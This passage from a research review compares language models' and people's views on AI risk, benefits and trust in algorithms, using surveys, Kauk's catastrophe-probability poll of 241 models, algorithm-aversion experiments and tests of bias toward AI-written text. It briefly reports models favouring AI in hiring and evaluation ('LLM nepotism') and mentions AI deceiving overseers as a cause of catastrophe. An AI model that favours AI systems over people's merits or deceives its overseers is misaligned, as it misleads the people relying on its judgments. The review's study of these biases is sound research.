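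Rejecting a complete lack of rules doesn't set models apart from people either. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) compares the views of the public and AI researchers on how governments should treat AI that has experiences of its own. About 70% of the public and 78% of the researchers rejected the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, but 66% of the public wanted immediate regulation, compared with only 41% of the researchers. If ordinary AI produces a similar pattern, Opper's question was too easy to reveal a lean in either direction. Questions about specific restrictions that include a date and a cost would separate the models better.

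### How the human sample changes the verdict

Enock and Margetts asked British adults in December 2025 to place AI chatbots on a slider from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms). The average was 56.7 and the median 60, so people were mildly favourable overall.

To set this beside scores from 1 to 5, one can stretch those scores so that 1 becomes 0 and 5 becomes 100:

rescaled score = 25 × (average − 1)

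Bojić and colleagues instead divided each average by 5. The human average of 2.97 is just below the neutral point of 3, but dividing it by 5 gives 59.4%, which looks like mild approval because the lowest possible answer, 1, becomes 20% instead of 0%. If 1 is rescaled to 0 and 5 to 100, the human average is 49.

A third survey shows how much results depend on who agrees to take part. Romberg, Gummer and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Panels*, surveyed 1,201 people in Germany in June 2026 using a standard scale of attitudes to AI. They also asked whether people would join a "hybrid panel", in which AI models answer some of the survey questions alongside human members. Those likely to join averaged 3.63 on the scale, and those unlikely to join averaged 3.13.

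| Respondents | Subject | Rescaled score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023–24 | AGI | 78 |
| Average of seven models, 2023–24 | AGI | 69 |
| Germans likely to join a hybrid panel, 2026 | AI | 66 |
| Bard, 2023–24 | AGI | 58 |
| British adults, 2025 | AI chatbots | 57 |
| Germans unlikely to join a hybrid panel, 2026 | AI | 53 |
| Average of three mainly Serbian samples, 2024 | AGI | 49 |

The seven models are 20 points warmer toward AI than Bojić and colleagues' human samples, 12 points warmer than the British adults, and only 3 points warmer than the Germans who would join a hybrid panel. Bard's score is almost the same as the British adults'. The comparison is rough because the questions differ, and someone can like chatbots but fear AGI. Different questions cannot explain the gap between the two German groups, though, because both answered the same ones. A model that scored 3.4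 on that scale would look pro-AI compared with one German group and anti-AI compared with the other.

Enock and Margetts' sample was representative of the United Kingdom in age, gender and region, but 92.7% of its members had used a chatbot, compared with 58% of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Their respondents came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and its users are probably more at ease with technology than the average Briton. If the respondents also view AI more favorably, comparing a model with this sample would understate its pro-AI lean relative to the country as a whole.

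Gender matters as well. Enock and Margetts found men consistently more positive about chatbots than women, and the mostly female sample in Bojić and colleagues' study was by far the least positive about AI of the three. The gap between models and people would have been 1.02 points if the study had included only that sample, and 0.68 if it had included only the futurists.

Some respondents may have a chatbot answer the survey, which would make the human answers look more like the models'. In the German survey, 6% admitted to using AI to write or choose answers in their work on Prolific. If using AI raised these people's scores by 0.8 points, the whole sample's average would rise by only 0.05, so the problem is minor at that level.

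People's answers to similar policy questions can differ even more. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of a survey series on AI and sentience, reports that 69% of people supported a ban on developing sentient AI. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* covers nearly the same proposal, a government ban on AI that has subjective experience, but reports that only 31% of the public agreed with it and 41% disagreed.

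A fair comparison therefore needs a sample recruited without regard to interest in AI, as well as matching questions and dates. When a model advises the general public, the best comparison is with the public of the country where it is used. The staff of AI companies would be the best comparison group for testing a claim that models repeat their makers' opinions.

### A yes/no test about existential threat

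One ready-made test, "believes-AIs-are-not-an-existential-threat-to-humanity", measures beliefs about AI's danger rather than warmth toward AI. It belongs to a large collection of test sets that Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. For each item, the model reads a statement and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it would make that statement. A statement might be that fears of AI wiping out humanity are exaggerated. The answer key lists the answers that fit the belief in the test's name, and the score is the percentage of the model's answers that match, so a high score means that the model tends to deny the threat.

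There appear to be no published scores on this set for models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers also use the collection for purposes other than measuring opinions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses 36 of the collection's sets to test whether adding a fixed vector to a model's internal activity changes its behaviour. The method worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. Such tests look at how far the answers move, so the starting score is of little interest.

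A language model wrote the statements, which is a weakness in a test of language models' views on AI. *Improving Model-Written Evals for AI Safety Benchmarking* compares model-written and human-written questions about power-seeking, another subject in AI safety, and finds that they differed markedly in topic and meaning. Even with an improved generation method, a simple classifier could still tell the two kinds apart 70% of the time. If the existential-threat set has the same problem, it may leave out arguments that people would think of and repeat ones that models readily produce.

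The yes/no format also discards the degree of belief. A model that puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% could reasonably agree that AI is an existential threat, because a one-in-ten chance is alarming, or disagree, because the catastrophe probably won't happen. So two models with the same estimate could get opposite scores, and models with estimates of 10% and 60% could get the same score.

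## The probability models give to an AI catastrophe

A probability shows degree of belief, which a yes/no answer leaves out. When Kauk asked language models in November 2026 for the probability of an AI catastrophe, their estimates clustered around 10% and varied far less than human answers to the same question.

### One question, 3,330 times

Kauk took his models from the catalogue of OpenRouter, a platform that sells access to models from many companies. He removed duplicates and models built for special purposes such as coding, role play or translation. The 241 models he analysed came from 33 developers, 17 based in the United States, 13 in China and 3 elsewhere. The oldest dates from May 2023, and about half came out in or after March 2026.

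Each model received a single message, with no system prompt and no access to the web. The message began with the question, from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, of how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The model had to reply with a best estimate between 0 and 1, a range it was 90% confident contained the probability, the most likely main cause from a list of four, and a justification of at most 150 words.

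Many recent models can "reason", or write out intermediate steps before answering, and users can often choose how much they do this. Kauk queried every model at every reasoning setting it offered and repeated each query five times. The 3,330 calls cost about $35.

At their default settings, the models gave a median estimate of 10.0% for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and the middle 90% of models gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. Loss of control over AI was the main cause in 88% of the answers, and competition between companies or countries was the main cause in another 10%. Organisational failures accounted for 1%, and malicious use for almost none.

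### Dearer models give higher estimates

Kauk compared groups of models by their odds, which for a probability p are

odds = p / (1 − p)

A probability of 10% corresponds to odds of 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The table gives the percentage change in the odds, adjusted for the other characteristics, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Difference between models or settings | Best estimate | Upper end of the range |
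|---|---|---|
| Price ten times higher | +29% (16 to 43) | +49% (35 to 65) |
| Chinese developer instead of US | +25% (3 to 52) | +38% (14 to 69) |
| Released a year later | +6% (−8 to 22) | +21% (5 to 38) |
| No reasoning instead of medium | +5% (0 to 11) | −7% (−12 to −2) |
| Maximum reasoning instead of medium | +7% (−1 to 15) | +14% (5 to 23) |

Excluding the cheapest 2% and the most expensive 2%, prices ranged from about $0.03 to about $16 per million input tokens. The odds of catastrophe rise by a factor of 1.29 with each tenfold increase in price, so they roughly double across this range. For a typical model, the estimate rises from 7.0% to 13.2%. Kauk uses price as a stand-in for capability because more expensive models tend to be more capable, but he calls it imperfect. The result does not show that making a model more capable makes it more pessimistic.

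The difference between countries is small. If a US model estimated the risk at 10%, an otherwise similar Chinese model would estimate it at about 12%. This difference is also uncertain, because a joint test of all three regions fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

More reasoning hardly changed the best estimate but raised the upper end of the range. Compared with medium reasoning, the upper end was 1.5 percentage points lower with no reasoning and 2.7 points higher with maximum reasoning. The lower end moved by only about half a point.

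Newer models did not give higher estimates, but their estimates varied less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among later ones. The estimates also did not depend on whether a model's parameters were public, although the pro-AI lean in Trabelsi and colleagues' January results did.

### Are the models more worried than the researchers?

The models' median probability of an AI catastrophe is higher than the researchers' (10% against 5%), but their mean is lower (10.2% against 16.2%). To see how both can be true, suppose ten researchers answered 0, 1, 1, 3, 5, 5, 10, 20, 45 and 72%. Their median would be 5% and their mean 16.2%, as in the real survey. The two highest answers account for 117 of the 162 points in the total. Without them, the mean would drop to 5.6%, but the median only to 4%.

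Hardly any models gave answers like those two, and at least 95% averaged below the researchers' mean. At least 5% of the researchers answered 0%, but no model averaged zero. The standard deviation was 23.0 points for the researchers' answers and only 4.6 for the models'. Averaging five runs per model makes the models look slightly more alike than they are, but single answers would still have a standard deviation of only about 6 points.

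The median is better for comparing a typical model with a typical researcher, and the models' median estimate of the probability of catastrophe is higher. The mean is better for combining a group's opinions into a single probability, with every member counting equally, but it is more sensitive to who takes part. If 1% of a sample answered 80% instead of 5%, the mean would rise by 0.75 percentage points and the median would barely move.

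That matters because only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that worried people did not produce the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had given little thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%. This is good evidence for the median but weaker evidence for the mean, which a fairly small number of very worried respondents could raise.

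The result also depends on which version of the question the models' answers are compared with. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports several versions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an adapted version that an audience at Harvard University answered before a discussion of the subject.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median | Mean |
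|---|---|---|---|
| 241 models | Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 10% | 10.2% |
| 1,321 researchers | The same | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 researchers | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 researchers | The same, through human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| 2,704 researchers | Extremely bad outcomes of advanced AI, such as extinction | 5% | 9.0% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or disempowerment, adapted wording | 40–60% | 50.5% |

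Loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than a catastrophe from any cause. Yet the researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked the general question. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made the outcome seem more likely. The models' median estimate equals that of the researchers asked about loss of control.

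The Harvard audience was about 40 percentage points more pessimistic than the models. Its members chose to attend an event about AI risk, so their views are a poor guide to public opinion. Their answers do show that some people can find an estimate of 10% complacent, even if others find it alarmist.

### What the wording may add

Critics of the researcher survey argue that its questions encourage alarming answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects that many of them are written from the viewpoint of people who already fear extinction. In some, for example, respondents are told to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complains that the questions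 about extinction don't specify how it would happen. Grace replies that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers see extinction as a real concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

Kauk's question does not contain the assumption that Dietterich singles out, but it mentions only a catastrophe. Another question in the same survey partly tests whether this matters. It asked researchers to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad. Their median for extremely bad outcomes was again 5%, but the mean was only 9.0%, even though this question did assume that the machines would exist. Asking about catastrophe alone may therefore have raised the highest answers without changing the typical one. No one appears to have given models the question that includes good outcomes. If their estimates were lower on it, part of the 10% would come from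 how Kauk asked the question.

The models also had to give a number, because Kauk counted a reply as valid only if it contained an estimate. They seem to have rarely refused, since 70 of the 110 invalid replies were technical failures, which leaves at most 40 refusals in 3,330 calls. A person who thinks the probability is unknowable can leave a question blank, but researchers rarely did. According to AI Impacts, an average of 96% of those who saw a question in the survey answered it. But people and models that are willing to give a number may not have good grounds for it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has put the risk at 10% to 20%, says anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

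The way a question asks for a probability can change the answer enormously. AI Impacts discusses a 2023 experiment in which people first read the odds of some unlikely events (death by lightning, for example, at 1 in 300,000) and then estimated the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those given to another prompt asking for the risk. Grace doubts that this undermines the researcher survey. She argues that someone who meant 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%, and she knows of only one experiment that found the effect. Kauk told the models to use as many decimal places as they needed, which at least allowed for tiny probabilities. Repeating his study with "1 in X" would show whether the models' answers depend less on the wording of the question than people's do.

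Kauk's list of causes could also have influenced the estimates. It names four dangers, with examples that include engineered diseases, automated warfare and AI systems that only appear to be under control. The researchers who answered the original question did not receive this list. A model processes the whole message before it writes the first digit of its estimate, so the examples could raise the number even though the question about causes comes later. Kauk shuffled the causes for each call so that none would always have the advantage of being listed first. Testing whether the list itself matters would require asking the same question without it.

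The 88% is the share of answers that chose loss of control as the main cause *if* a catastrophe happened, and the models could not answer "unclear" or "something else". It does not mean that models expect humans to lose control of AI, or that they consider misuse of AI harmless. A terrorist attack with an engineered virus could be more likely than a loss of control and still be less likely to end humanity.

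### Where does 10% come from?

Kauk thinks the estimates probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by post-training. A word such as "survey" or "expert" appears in 18% of the explanations, but this is only a rough measure of how often models borrow published estimates. An explanation might mention experts without taking a number from them, and a model might repeat a published number without mentioning its source. The explanation also comes after the estimate in the reply, so it may justify a number the model had already produced.

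The models could have borrowed from many published estimates. Besides the survey results, these include 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and about 20% from Elon Musk, both listed by Axios. The researchers' median answer to the question the models received was 5%, so the models did not simply repeat it. But combining the survey's medians and means with the estimates of famous people could easily give a figure near 10%.

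Two open polls by Opper, each of about 50 models, asked for the probability of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI, a broader category than Kauk's. One told the models to rely on their own reasoning instead of "parroting" someone else's estimate. The overall answer was 10% to 20%, and several models cited surveys anyway. Grok 4 gave 10%, citing a median of 10% from the 2023 researcher survey. That was the median for the question about loss of control, while the general question and the one with a 100-year limit both had medians of 5%.

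In the other poll, Opper asked the models to build a mathematical model of the risk from first principles, without using anyone else's estimate or adjusting the result afterwards. The median was 21%, slightly above the range from the first poll, but GPT-5.5 pro gave 1% and DeepSeek V3.2 gave 64%. DeepSeek V3.2 had answered 10% to 20% in the first poll.

Most of the calculations multiply a few guesses together. Qwen3.7 Plus, for example, put the chance of human-level AI at 85%, the chance that its goals would conflict with ours at 75%, and the chance that this would kill us at 95%:

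0.85 × 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 0.61

GLM 5 used lower guesses and added another step, which brought its answer down to 4%. Neither model had data to support its figures, so their answers only look precise.

Some of the final answers don't even follow from the calculations. Grok 4's multiplication gave 7.8%, which it raised to 12% by adding an unspecified allowance for rare events. Trinity Large Thinking calculated 10.6% and then reported 7%. GPT-5.5 pro made a plain arithmetical error. Its formula was

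P = 1 − exp[−h C₀ pₐ pₑ (eʳᵀ − 1) / r]

where C₀ is the starting amount of computing power, r its yearly growth, T the number of years and h the danger per unit of computing. The other two terms are the chance that a dangerous system's goals are wrong (pₐ) and the chance that this leads to catastrophe (pₑ). With the values it chose (h = 10⁻⁹, C₀ = 10⁶, pₐ = 0.05, pₑ = 0.20, r = 0.30 and T = 30), the expression in brackets comes to −0.27, not the −0.01 it reported. The probability should have been about 24% instead of 1%.

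These polls are informal, and with only one answer from each model, real disagreement cannot be told apart from chance. Still, the results fit Kauk's explanation. If the models had agreed on 10% because they shared a method for estimating the risk, their answers should not have varied so widely when they were asked to show it. Their agreement more likely reflects the number people usually give.

Models can also move towards expert survey estimates when other models mention them. In Opper's six-model debate on literal extinction, Kimi K2.5 lowered its estimate from 25% to 10% because isolated groups of people would probably survive even a terrible disaster, and because other models had pointed out that expert surveys put the risk at 5% to 10%. The likelihood of survivors is a good reason to distinguish extinction from disempowerment. But Kimi K2.5 treated the surveys as estimates of extinction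 alone, although they also covered disempowerment. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the risk researchers estimated was for literal extinction.

Borrowing from published estimates does not obviously explain why more expensive models state higher risks, or why more reasoning raises the upper end of the range. Kauk considers whether models are beginning to understand their own abilities, which might give newer and more capable ones better grounds for their estimates. But newer models may also agree more with each other because they share more training text or similar post-training. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates follow measured capabilities, and whether they persist in a model trained without any published estimates. He also notes that his data come from only one English prompt, one platform and the default settings.

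### When users ask in their own words

Few people ask a chatbot for a probability and a 90% range. They are more likely to ask whether AI is dangerous, and there is very little evidence about how chatbots answer that question.

Business Insider asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok to list and rank the ways AI might cause human extinction, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI回答如何毁灭人类，杀手机器人被排在最后* (2026). All four rated human misuse of AI, such as making biological weapons, as more pressing than an attack by AI itself. A robot uprising like the one in the *Terminator* films came last. ChatGPT added that there was no consensus that extinction was likely or inevitable.

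This looks like the reverse of Kauk's result, in which almost no answers chose malicious use. The difference is partly in the definitions. Kauk's category of loss of control includes AI systems that pursue badly chosen goals or deceive their overseers, even if they have no robots and don't hate humanity. Gemini ranked that kind of loss of control as the most likely AI catastrophe in Business Insider's test too, and Claude described a gradual version in which people come to depend on AI for economic, political and military decisions. Besides the main cause, Business Insider asked why experts found each possibility credible and what could prevent it, which encourages models to discuss present dangers and practical remedies.

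ChatGPT gave the science writer Julian Cribb a similar mixture of warning and reassurance. Cribb (2026) reports in *How AI thinks it might end humans* that it called extinction "a possible future risk, not an inevitable outcome" and then listed five ways it could happen, starting with loss of control.

Both of these questions mentioned extinction, so neither shows whether chatbots bring it up on their own. Trabelsi and colleagues' advice questions can't show this either, because someone who asks for the best careers or investments has not asked about dangers. No published study appears to count how often models mention catastrophe in answer to neutral questions, such as how AI will change the next twenty years, or to measure whether people feel more or less worried after reading the answers. Without such research, the 10% figure is weak evidence of whether chatbots alarm or reassure their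 users.

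## Choosing between a human expert and an algorithm

People have to decide whether to rely on a doctor or a diagnostic program, or on an admissions officer or a formula that ranks applicants. Bo and colleagues gave language models adapted versions of two psychology experiments on this choice. Older models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but bet on the algorithms. By January 2026, newer models no longer gave the experts higher ratings.

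### Algorithm aversion in people

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict how well business students had done, using data from the students' applications. A statistical formula also made predictions for these students. Some participants first saw how 15 of their own predictions had turned out, some saw 15 of the formula's, some saw both and some saw neither. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the formula's would determine a cash bonus.

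The formula was more accurate than the human in all five studies, yet people who had seen its results, including its mistakes, bet on it less often than people who had not. This happened even when the task was to rank US states by airline passengers, where the formula's average error was about half that of the participants. Seeing a human's larger errors did not reduce people's confidence in the human in the same way. Participants who had not seen the formula's results were more confident in it than in the human, so the aversion in these studies came from seeing the formula make mistakes.

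*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Lehmann and Bos, 2019) examines what people say about algorithms before seeing any results. People trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective, and describing a task as more objective raised their trust. In a field test, people were more likely to click on an advertisement for algorithmic dating advice if it presented dating as a matter of quantifiable data.

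People don't always avoid algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) named the opposite tendency and described the earlier evidence as mixed.

### Ratings of trust

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which their choices show. Bo and colleagues measured both in language models. They adapted Castelo and colleagues' survey to measure stated preferences and Dietvorst and colleagues' bets to measure revealed preferences.

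In the survey, eight models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm on a scale of 1 to 100 for 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. Each model rated every task 100 times. The table shows the average rating for the human expert minus the average rating for the algorithm.

| Family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-3.5 Turbo: 8.6 | GPT-4 Turbo: 10.9 |
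| Llama 3 | 8B: 30.7 | 70B: 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 28.0 | 70B: 20.0 |
| Claude 3 | Haiku: 17.4 | Sonnet: 5.1 |

Five of the eight models favoured the human on every task, while the people in the original survey favoured the human on 77% of their tasks. The models, especially the larger ones, also tended to show the widest gaps on the same tasks as people did.

The prompt's wording favoured the human because it named a specialist for each task, such as a cardiologist or a pilot, but called the alternative only "an algorithm". There is also no correct answer to how much one should trust an algorithm to recommend music. The ratings show a difference in stated trust, but they don't show that the models were wrong.

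### Bets on the better predictor

For each of six tasks, Bo and colleagues gave the models ten predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the true outcomes. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%. They then told the model to bet $100 on one of them for the next case. The correct choice was the more accurate predictor. This was the human in half the trials, so a model that always chose correctly would have bet on the algorithm 50% of the time.

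As a group, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance and 69.6% when it was to predict whether offenders would reoffend. The preference was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm in 52.8% of trials, chose the cardiologist in 34.6%, and expressed no preference in the rest. When the researchers relabelled both predictors as algorithms in two of the tasks, the models showed no consistent preference, so the labels "human" and "algorithm" probably caused the imbalance.

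To measure the bias separately from a model's skill at reading the records, Bo and colleagues used a relative risk:

relative risk = P(right bet when the algorithm is better) / P(right bet when the human is better)

A value above 1 means that a model recognises the better predictor more readily when it is the algorithm. Their regression results supply a worked case. The regression gives each situation a score x, which converts to a probability by

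p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

On a typical task, the smaller models bet correctly about 31% of the time when the human was better and about 78% of the time when the algorithm was better, a relative risk of about 2.5. The log-odds of a correct bet, x, rose by 2.04, from −0.78 to 1.26.

A model can have a relative risk near 1 whether it chooses well or badly. GPT-4 Turbo came close to 1 by usually choosing correctly, and Llama 3.1 8B did so by betting more or less at random. Of the 48 combinations of model and task, 35 had a relative risk significantly above 1 and three significantly below 1.

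Preferring the algorithm would be sensible only if the model started with a very firm estimate that the algorithm was more accurate. Some initial preference might be reasonable, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite a review of 136 studies in which algorithms beat human forecasters by 10% on average. But suppose a model starts with accuracy estimates of 70% for the algorithm and 60% for the human, and is then shown that the algorithm got five of ten predictions right and the human nine. It should bet on the human unless its starting estimates carry as much weight as more than 40 earlier predictions by each.

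### When ratings and bets disagree

On the tasks that both experiments covered, six of the eight models favoured the human in their ratings and the algorithm in their bets. Differences in the information provided may explain some of this reversal, since the models saw a track record when they placed their bets but had no information about accuracy when they gave their ratings. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this makes direct comparison difficult. Having the models bet without a track record, as some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants did, would show how much of the difference comes from betting and how much from the extra information.

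The 2024 results are also nearly the reverse of what Dietvorst and colleagues found in people. Their participants started out more confident in the formula but turned to the human after seeing the formula make mistakes. The language models rated the human higher at first, then bet on the algorithm even after seeing it do worse.

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, found a much smaller gap between ratings and behaviour in GPT-4. They gave it pairs of numerical predictions, some labelled as coming from a human or a machine-learning model, and asked for a final prediction and a trust score for each source. They then calculated how far the final prediction relied on each one:

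weight on the human = |algorithm − final| / (|human − final| + |algorithm − final|)

If the human predicts 40, the algorithm predicts 60 and the final answer is 52, the weight on the human is 8/20, or 40%. When both sources had similar, large errors, labeling a source "human" lowered its weight by 1.5 percentage points compared with no label, while labeling it as machine learning made no clear difference. Neither label significantly changed the trust scores.

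Feng and colleagues call this a systematic discounting of human advice, but the effect is tiny. It would move the final answer by about 0.3 units when two predictions are 20 units apart. They also conclude that GPT-4 penalized human errors more than algorithmic ones, but their regression does not support this. Each extra unit of error in the previous round reduced the weight given to a human source by 0.29 points and the weight given to a machine-learning source by 0.30.

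### The reversal in January 2026

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated their experiments on six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Llama 4. The average gap in stated trust fell to nearly zero. Only GPT-5's gap was statistically significant, and it favoured the algorithm. All six models gave the algorithm the higher rating more often than chance.

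The average gap can be near zero even if a model usually rates the algorithm higher, as long as it favors the human by a larger margin on the remaining tasks. For example, a model that rated the algorithm 5 points higher on 18 tasks and the human 10 points higher on the other 9 would have an average gap of zero. The newer models still preferred human experts for subjective tasks.

The bets changed too. These probabilities of a right bet, calculated from the two regressions, are for a typical task.

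| Models | Human is better | Algorithm is better | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% | 1.4 |
| Smaller, January 2026 | 93% | 98% | 1.05 |
| Larger, January 2026 | 96% | 99.6% | 1.03 |

The remaining bias was statistically borderline (p = 0.06). But the relative risk must approach 1 when a model is nearly always right, even if most of its few mistakes go in one direction. The smaller models of January 2026 bet wrongly about 6.6% of the time when the human was better and 1.6% when the algorithm was, a ratio of about four to one, compared with about three to one for the smaller models of 2024. The newer models were clearly better at reading the records, but it is less clear that the label had stopped influencing their bets. Repeating the test with closer records, such as seven correct predictions against six, would make any bias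 easier to detect.

This study's evidence that language models trust human experts more comes from models from 2023 and 2024. This is easy to miss because the article came out in 2026 and its abstract gives only the older results. The newer result may not hold for models that have come out since January.

Bo and colleagues suggest that better reasoning and more favorable views of AI in the training text may have caused the change, but they tested neither explanation. Pew's surveys cast some doubt on the second, because US adults have become more worried about AI since 2021.

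Recent studies of people do not provide a single human baseline for comparison with the models either. In Fu and Hanaki's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (2024), students relied more on ChatGPT than on other students when judging how much of a fake news article a human had written. Dolan's *People trust human nurses more than AI* (2026) reports that people still find health advice more credible when it comes from human nurses. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a gap between stated trust and behavior, similar to the one in the 2024 models. Participants rated AI advisers as more trustworthy than human ones, but neither kind of adviser changed their donation decisions.

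### Is an algorithm an AI?

Dietvorst and colleagues use "algorithm" for any evidence-based forecasting rule, including a simple equation for predicting students' grades. Someone could trust such an equation but distrust chatbots, so preferring algorithms does not necessarily mean preferring AI.

In their survey of trust, Bo and colleagues varied the name given to the algorithm. The 2024 models rated an "expert algorithm" higher than a plain "algorithm", and rated an "LLM agent", meaning an AI system built on a large language model, lower. They rated the human expert highest in every version and gave their lowest ratings to the kind of system they themselves were. The researchers did not try these names in the bets, so the bets show a lean towards algorithms but do not show whether the same models would have bet on an AI.

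The word "expert" also matters when it describes a person. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, asked four models yes/no questions and told them how friends, human experts or other language models had supposedly answered. On one set of reading questions, when nine experts gave the wrong answer, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when nine language models did. Friends had about as much influence as language models, so the models deferred to expertise rather than to humans in general.

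*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) compared AI systems with people who had no special expertise. It showed twelve open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven supposed participants. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the participants were unlabelled, 17.4% when they were labelled "AI assistant" and 11.8% when they were labelled "human participant". The rates for unlabelled and human-labelled participants are not clearly different.

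Most of the extra agreement with AI assistants may have little to do with AI. When Soffer and colleagues instead assigned a model and the other participants to "Group Blue", a meaningless category, the figure was 16.4%. Telling a model that it belongs to the same group as its advisers seems to be enough to make it agree with them more. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering removed most of the effect.

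### Assigning work to people or AI

Workplace studies refer to AI explicitly. *BiasLab* (2026) reports that models uniformly preferred AI-assisted hiring, and cautions organisations against relying on a model's advice about whether to adopt it. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) describes models that, when evaluating people, reward favourable signals about AI that are unrelated to merit.

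The most recent test of delegation gives a less one-sided picture. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, had 800 people and 21 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, act as managers. For each project, they learned how much more or less accurate a human worker would be than an AI system, and how much the human would enjoy the project compared with their usual work. The researchers modelled the chance of choosing the human with the same conversion from score to probability as above, where

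x = a + b × (human accuracy − AI accuracy) + c × enjoyment

The ratio b/c is the number of points of enjoyment that offset one point of accuracy. For people it was about 3.5, so a worker who was 10 points less accurate than the AI had to enjoy the project about 35 points more than their usual work to make up for it.

Both people and models put more weight on accuracy for more important projects, but most models shifted much further. People's ratio rose from 3.0 for low-stakes projects to 6.1 for high-stakes ones. At high stakes, 19 of the 21 models had a higher ratio than people. Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, chose the more accurate worker every time accuracy and enjoyment conflicted in high-stakes projects, whether that worker was the human or the AI. The smallest difference in accuracy was 5 points, so neither label outweighed a 5-point difference in those cases. This is evidence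 against a strong lean toward either humans or AI, although the models received the difference as a number and did not have to infer it from a track record.

A weaker lean would show up in *a*, which determines the choice when the workers are equally accurate and the human would enjoy the project as much as their usual work. But a preference for the AI in that case would be hard to interpret, because a person who takes on the project has to stop their usual work, whereas giving it to the AI gets both jobs done. If the human had nothing else to do, the AI would lose this advantage, and a model that still chose the AI would show a lean.

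## Judging work by whether a human or an AI wrote it

A model can rely on an algorithm's forecasts without rating AI writing highly. Models often rate AI-written text above human-written text when researchers hide who wrote it. But they usually rate the same text lower when researchers credit it to an AI rather than a human, although the size of this label effect varies enormously.

### Products, papers and films

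The 2025 version of Laurito and colleagues' study covers 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Each item already had a human-written description (an advertisement from an online shop, an abstract or a plot summary). Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, wrote their own versions. The same models, acting as shoppers or readers, then saw the human and AI descriptions of an item side by side, with no authors named, and had to recommend one.

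The researchers tried to give the human and AI versions the same content. For products, GPT-4 reduced the human advertisement to a list of features, and the models wrote from that list. For papers, the models received the full text without its abstract and had to match the length of the human abstract, because otherwise they wrote abstracts two to three times as long. For films, they received only the title and year, so the human and AI summaries could differ in content as well as style.

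People made the same choices, but only for the texts by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The table shows how often models and people chose the AI version.

| Item | Writer | Models | People | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | +53 |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | +37 |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | +17 |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | +11 |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | +12 |
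| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 |

The last column shows the models' pro-AI lean relative to people. It is large for products and modest or absent elsewhere. The human figures come from only 13 research assistants, six for each kind of item, and Laurito and colleagues call them preliminary. If one of the six switched from never choosing the AI text to always choosing it, the human average would rise by about 17 points. That would roughly close the gaps for papers and films, but not for products.

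### Quality, style and order

Laurito and colleagues argue that any real advantage of AI prose should appeal to people too, so the rate at which people choose it is a plausible upper limit on how often quality could justify the choice. This assumes that the human assistants judged the texts at least as well as the models did, which is doubtful for technical abstracts. There is a further reason to suspect bias in the product comparisons. A clear abstract may be some evidence of a careful paper, but a better advertisement was no evidence of a better purchase, since both descriptions were for the same product.

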